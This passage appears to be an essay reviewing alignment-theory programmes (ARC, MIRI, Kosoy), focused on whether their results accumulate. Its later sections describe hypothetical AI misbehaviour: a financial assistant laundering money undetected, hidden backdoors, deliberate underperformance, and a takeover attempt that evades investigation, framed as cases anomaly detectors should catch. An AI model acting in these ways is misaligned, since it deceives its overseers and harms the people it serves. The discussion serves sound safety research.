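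In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who teaches a course on alignment theory, claims that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. But he adds that people might leave the work of understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan relies on something like this exception. ARC wants an algorithm that takes a network and returns a number. It does not seek explanations that people can understand, because it thinks it is unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be understandable. If an AI system designed such an algorithm and proved a limit on its error, a computer could check the proof and a company could run the algorithm, even if nobody could say why it worked. For common kinds of behaviour, engineers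 could also compare its estimates with sampling results.

This is a strong reply to the medallists' complaint, as far as it applies to ARC, but it requires the right kind of theorem. A proof that a good estimator exists for every network might not tell anyone how to build one. Even an explicit algorithm can be useless in practice. One of OpenAI's October results was a faster way to calculate the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon. Ignoring constant factors, the saving would be far below one part in a billion even for an input of a trillion numbers. ARC's conjecture would have to specify an algorithm that runs fast enough on real networks.

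People would still have to understand what the estimator measures, because ARC wants companies to train models against its estimates. In an earlier version of the plan, ARC would also search during training for the kinds of request most likely to cause a catastrophe. If the catastrophe detector missed a type of harm, such as slow manipulation of the company's staff, training could favour a model that caused it. The estimated risk would then be tiny even though every theorem about the estimator was true.

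### Whether alignment resembles the Riemann hypothesis

Three days after the Riemann proof appeared, Snider (2026) argued in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that the proof made automated safety research more plausible. Snider accepts that it is a sign that powerful AI is near, but notes that Claude became a superhuman mathematician before AI had broad autonomy in the real world, and that it worked on the proof for a long time without giving up or persuading Alpöge to try an easier problem. Snider hopes that a model willing to work through 175,000 Lean files could also work through the billions of features inside a neural network.

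Snider has thin evidence that such a model can be trusted, mainly that nothing is known to have gone wrong in one project. Other AI models attacked real computer systems in the same year. The Riemann proof also required unusually little trust in the model, because Lean would have rejected a dishonest proof. Nobody has a comparable way to check a model's account of what a billion features do.

A commenter named Random Developer replied that it depends on whether automated researchers have anything to find. If alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, an AI proof of the hypothesis is excellent news. But the commenter suspects that only weak alignment exists, and that it would fail the first time a superintelligence had a strong reason to break it. In that case, an AI system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would help companies build a superintelligence without helping anyone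 control it. The commenter admits that this is an intuition, not an argument.

Conjecture-driven theorists are better placed than most to investigate whether some safety requirement is impossible to meet. If one is, an AI prover might be able to show it, and governments would then have a stronger reason to stop companies from building a superintelligence. But someone would first have to state the requirement exactly. The Riemann hypothesis already had an exact statement when Alpöge and Claude began working on it, whereas researchers still disagree about what it would mean for a superintelligence to be aligned.

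Faster provers may not gain theorists much time, because the same progress brings dangerous AI closer. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. In that case, theorists might do more good by preparing precise questions for those systems than by trying to answer the questions themselves.

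ARC could easily test how much of this preparation AI can already do. It could give a model an unpublished draft of a conjecture in which its researchers have found a flaw, and ask the model to find the flaw and propose a new statement. The researchers would then judge whether the new statement still expressed their original concern.

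## Whether the results accumulate

Defenders of conjecture-driven theory say that its results are cumulative, meaning that later researchers can use a theorem without sharing the plan that produced it. The older programmes now have enough history to check this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its best-known theorem in 2016, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been reformulating the same basic problem since 2021. Three signs would support the claim:

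1. Outsiders extend a result, by proving something that depends on it or by applying it to a new case.
2. A negative result closes a direction, so that later researchers stop spending time on it.
3. A later formulation keeps what an earlier one got right, so that old work still counts after the question changes.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what you know. The trillionth digit of pi is fixed, but if you haven't calculated it, you can sensibly give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires certainty about everything that logic implies.

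In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI solved a version of the problem, which they called logical induction, by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the probability the algorithm currently gives the statement. A trader is any program that decides fairly quickly what to buy and sell each day. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can set prices that no such trader exploits.

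Suppose the algorithm always priced the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7 at 30 cents. A trader could sell shares in thousands of such claims, collecting 30 cents for each and paying out an average of 10. To prevent this, the price has to settle near 10 cents. Similar arguments show that the probabilities converge, obey the laws of probability in the limit, and come to reflect provable patterns before the algorithm has found the proofs. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theorem puts no useful limit on how long its prices can stay wrong.

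Logical induction combined the strengths of two earlier MIRI algorithms, one that respected logical relations between statements and one that learned from frequencies. Researchers outside MIRI have also helped extend it. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer worked with MIRI's Abram Demski to adapt the idea to decisions. Their agent keeps testing hypotheses about which actions bring high rewards and follows those whose predicted rewards arrive.

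ARC studied logical induction but chose a different approach. Christiano and colleagues note that a logical inductor resembles the estimator they want, but it learns by trusting whichever methods have done well so far. ARC wants estimates deduced from the structure of the problem, and its later ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour would presumably rule out a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues had proved that a logical inductor's guess about its own future estimate eventually agrees with its current estimate. ARC later wanted a similar property for its own estimator, but it took the idea from ordinary probability theory and could not reuse MIRI's proof.

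In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. This programme was newer than MIRI's work on logical induction and separate from it. MIRI had kept most of the programme private, so outsiders could not learn which ideas had failed or why, and the result did not help them rule out any research direction.

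In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It still planned some technical work but had become more pessimistic about it succeeding in time unless governments slowed AI down. Later that year its agent foundations team left to continue independently. This suggests that MIRI's results were accumulating too slowly for its own forecast of when dangerous AI would arrive, though it doesn't count against the theorem itself. Slow accumulation also fits the later argument by Soares, a co-author of the theorem, that alignment researchers rarely speed up one another's work.

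### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's agenda, first published in 2018, is closer to established mathematics. Kosoy wants to prove that learning agents will behave well. The usual proofs assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than the world.

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel. In this theory, a hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value in the worst case. Suppose a bet pays $10 on heads and costs $4 on tails, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 30% and 60%. In the worst case, the bet's expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = $0.20, so the agent accepts. If the chance of heads could be as low as 25%, the worst case would be an expected loss of 50 cents, and the agent would refuse.

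Economists had proposed this kind of rule in the 1980s. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much reward such an agent loses while it learns, by generalising a framework that machine learning theorists had built for other purposes. Kosoy's agenda therefore makes good use of outside results. There is less evidence that outsiders use its results, since most of the people who extend it work with Kosoy, and its theorems still concern idealised learners.

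### ARC's changing question

In 2021 ARC asked how to train a model to report the information it has, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault when someone may have tampered with the cameras. The main difficulty was that a model might learn to output whatever a person watching the cameras would conclude. ARC received 197 proposals for its prize and paid out $274,000 in early 2022. It sorted many of the proposals by approach and described counterexamples that defeated whole groups of them. The counterexamples were informal, but a newcomer could check an idea against them before spending months on it.

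Later that year, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* kept the diamond example but stopped asking the model for an answer. ARC instead proposed to explain why the cameras normally show the diamond, then check whether the same explanation covered a new case. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames of video. The picture does not change, but the usual explanation, that nobody has disturbed a stable arrangement of atoms, no longer applies. ARC admitted that it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and hoped that its work on heuristic arguments would supply one.

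In the no-coincidence conjecture, which ARC stated in 2023 and published in 2025, an algorithm still receives an explanation as advice, but it only has to accept or reject. The matching sampling principle of 2025 brought back numerical estimates. It also gave ARC a standard its earlier work had lacked, since anyone can compare an estimator's accuracy with that of sampling.

Cumulant propagation is the clearest case of work that survived these changes. In 2022 ARC used it as an example of a heuristic argument while working on the rest of the plan. By 2026 ARC had proved that a version of it beats sampling on wide random networks, and in an overview an ARC researcher calls that algorithm "one of the crown jewels" of the approach. ARC also published a researcher's judgement that it made faster theoretical progress in 2025 than in any year since at least 2022. This is an insider's impression,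 but it fits the record, because ARC proved most of its theorems about networks after it adopted the new standard.

### A negative result from inside ARC

ARC dropped one of its early goals, which was to find a single estimator that could sensibly combine any collection of arguments about any mathematical quantity. Christiano and colleagues, nearly all of them at ARC, had tried to specify what "sensibly" means.

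One of their examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. An estimator given none of the digits should estimate 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. Given that the first digit is 5, it should raise its estimate to 90.5. Given all twenty, it should output the true sum, 78. Before receiving the first digit, it should predict that its next estimate will be 90 on average, since a good estimator cannot predict its own errors.

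An estimator could satisfy this rule trivially, by recognising any question about its own future estimates and repeating its current one. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a stricter requirement, that the estimator's errors average zero over a specified collection of problems and are uncorrelated with certain simple estimates.

They tested this on permanents. Each way of choosing one entry from every row and column of a square table gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Three rough estimates of it use the row totals alone, the column totals alone, or the grand total alone. The best weighted sum of the three meets the requirement, but it gives a negative number for a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The permanent of a table with no negative entries is never negative. A more natural formula, which multiplies the row and column estimates and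 divides by the grand-total estimate, never goes negative on such tables but fails the requirement.

A second test concerned the average product of several correlated quantities. Working out the exact weights was at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the requirement was unlikely to work, and that any choice of problems to average over would be arbitrary anyway. They had no satisfactory replacement, and turned to modelling the activity inside networks.

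This closed a research direction in a way that outsiders can check. Some of the material was also useful later, when ARC returned to permanents in its 2026 work on random products and found good estimates for random tables. But ARC had partly reversed its position to get there. In 2024 it wanted an estimator that did not depend on a choice of problems to average over, whereas under the average-case matching sampling principle an estimator is judged by its accuracy on random instances. ARC now hopes to make the choice of problems less arbitrary by treating an unusual network as a typical member of some more structured family, but it has not yet done so.

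### What outsiders did with the no-coincidence conjecture

Glauber De Bona, who is not an ARC researcher, asked how much the 99% figure in the no-coincidence conjecture matters. That figure allows ARC's verifier to wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. De Bona's idea was to test both the original circuit and a translation of it. Complexity theory guarantees a fast translation that turns every wrongly accepted circuit into one without the property, and every other circuit into one with it. A circuit with the property passes both tests, but a wrongly accepted one passes both only if the verifier is also wrong about its translation.

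De Bona had to assume that in every round at least a fixed share of the translations expose the mistake. If that share is a half, 14 rounds cut the wrongly accepted circuits from 1% to less than one in a million. But the verifier gets much slower. If each translation squares the circuit's length, 14 rounds multiply the exponent in the running time by 16,384. This is still polynomial time, so the stronger conjecture follows, but the verifier would be too slow for anyone to run.

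So anyone who accepts De Bona's assumption and finds the one-in-a-million version implausible should also doubt ARC's version. De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false. The argument does not settle whether it is, but it makes the disagreement more specific.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) moved the question from circuits to random neural networks. Calling a network's behaviour a coincidence makes sense only if its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. For random circuits, they could rely on a recent proof by William Gay and colleagues. For very wide and fairly deep networks, they showed that near-independence requires a nonlinear activation function (the fixed function that each neuron applies) whose average output is zero when its inputs follow a standard bell curve.

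The common function that replaces negative values with zero fails this test, because its average output is about 0.399. Dunbar and Aaronson's formula gives two unrelated inputs a correlation of 0.32 after one such layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. Subtracting 0.399 from the function fixes this. Vaintrob, although a critic of ARC's plan, helped by pointing Dunbar and Aaronson to relevant parts of the theory they used.

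Dunbar and Aaronson then proposed a version of the conjecture for networks with n inputs and n outputs, without taking a view on whether it is true. In this version, the coincidence is that none of the 2^n possible inputs of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. As written, this version is almost certainly false. Each input has a 1 in 2^n chance of making all n outputs negative, so a random network should have about one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks will have none by chance. The verifier would have to accept all of those networks, so it could not also reject 99% of random networks, as the conjecture requires.

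This is easy to repair by asking only whether the first half of the outputs are all negative. With n = 20, about a million inputs would each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of this, the same odds as in ARC's circuits with n = 10. The theorem about activation functions doesn't depend on the faulty statement, so it still holds. A more serious limitation is that Dunbar and Aaronson proved a much weaker form of independence for networks than Gay and colleagues proved for circuits.

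Both follow-ups are real extensions by people who had not posed the original problem. But they extend the statement of the conjecture rather than a proof of it, so neither establishes whether neural networks are explainable.

ARC's contest may add more practical results. Entrants can keep their methods secret while they compete, but according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, they must release their code under an open-source licence to collect a prize. Anyone who refuses forfeits the prize to the next team. Later researchers will therefore be able to run the winning programs, though they may still have to work out why the programs succeed.

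### What is still missing

ARC's record is much worse on anomaly detection, which was the reason for wanting explanations in 2022. At that time, about a third of ARC's research was on how to use explanations to detect anomalies. By 2024 Christiano and colleagues could write the idea down as a formula. Let L(x, M(x)) be the loss of a model M on an input x, where a low loss means that the model appears to have done well. First, find a set of arguments Π that explains why the average loss is low in training. Then, for a new input x*, calculate

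G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π),

the loss that those arguments alone would lead one to expect. If the estimate is high but the actual loss is low, the model has succeeded for some other reason.

For example, a financial assistant may do well in training because it makes good investments. Suppose it then does well on a new task by laundering money in a way the loss function doesn't detect. Arguments about good investments would not predict this success, so the estimated loss would stay high and trigger an alarm.

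The formula relies on the general estimator G, which the same paper failed to specify, so it is not a complete definition. Two years later, anomaly detection still had no well-defined conjecture. ARC's 2026 overview says that its author can't begin to explain how anomaly detection would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

ARC did formalise one special case, backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It had suggested studying them in 2022, and Christiano and three colleagues later defined a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender must recognise the trigger when it appears. They proved that a fast defence exists whenever the functions are easy to learn from examples, but that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence works for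 all circuits of reasonable size. The second result is another useful negative one, and it supports ARC's decision to watch training. But the game still does not define what it means for a model to succeed for a different reason, because the trigger is just the random input on which the attacker changed the function's output.

The other gap is in ARC's work on structure. ARC says the belief that surprising behaviour must have a structural reason is among the oldest parts of its agenda, but that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which structure serves as advice to an estimator. Its results are accumulating on random networks, while the work on structure, the older and more important half of the plan, still has no finished example to build on.

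### Progress inside a formalism

A sceptic could accept every extension described here and still deny that alignment is any closer. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that alignment is primarily a relation between the model, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances, rather than a property of the model. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, we need to know the purpose of the request, how it affected others, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether the employee could have asked for clarification. A network's weights don't determine which of these matter. In the commenter's view, theorists assume that an abstraction, such as a catastrophe detector, handles the hard part, and then work rigorously on what is left.

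This is a good objection to anyone who thinks an estimator would be enough, but ARC doesn't think so, since it lists choosing what to align a model to as a separate problem. An estimator could still be valuable if it answered rough questions that people already know how to ask. Christiano tells another commenter that ARC's system would never report that a model is trying to take over. But someone could ask how likely an incident is to look horribly wrong if they investigated it, and the estimated probability should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins.

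Christiano concedes that this fails if the takeover is so successful that an investigation would find nothing. One could instead ask what an investigation would find if people shut down all the AI at the most revealing moment, and he thinks this would cover most cases. For the rest, ARC would have to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations. Anomaly detection was meant to do this, so the sceptic's objection is strongest where ARC has no conjecture.

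Logical induction is a real theorem that other theorists have extended, but ten years later nobody seems to have used it to predict or change how a trained network behaves. ARC's work could end the same way, producing estimators for transformers, Turing machines and systems from physics, each building on the last, without an AI company learning anything new about its model.

Telling the two kinds of progress apart requires test questions from outside the formalism. ARC suggested some good ones in 2022. In one, a defender commits to a method for detecting backdoors before an attacker decides how to hide one. In another, a character in a story written by a language model gets a factual question wrong, either because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because it predicts that the character would lie. A detector is given examples of only the first kind of error and has to flag the second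 kind when it appears. Christiano's comments imply a similar test with chess. If a program deliberately plays badly in certain positions, a good explanation should lead us to predict a lower chance of it winning from them.

The test should also show whether earlier results are helping. ARC could run successive versions of its method on the same hidden backdoors and compare them with the best interpretability tools available at the time. If each version catches more backdoors, and removing an earlier result makes the method worse, the work is accumulating towards alignment. If the methods keep beating sampling on ARC's own problems but do no better than chance on the backdoors, the sceptic is right. ARC doesn't need a frontier model to begin. It has pointed out that backdoors are easy to create even in tiny models, so someone else could hide one in a network the size of those in AlgZoo and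 challenge ARC to recognise the trigger.
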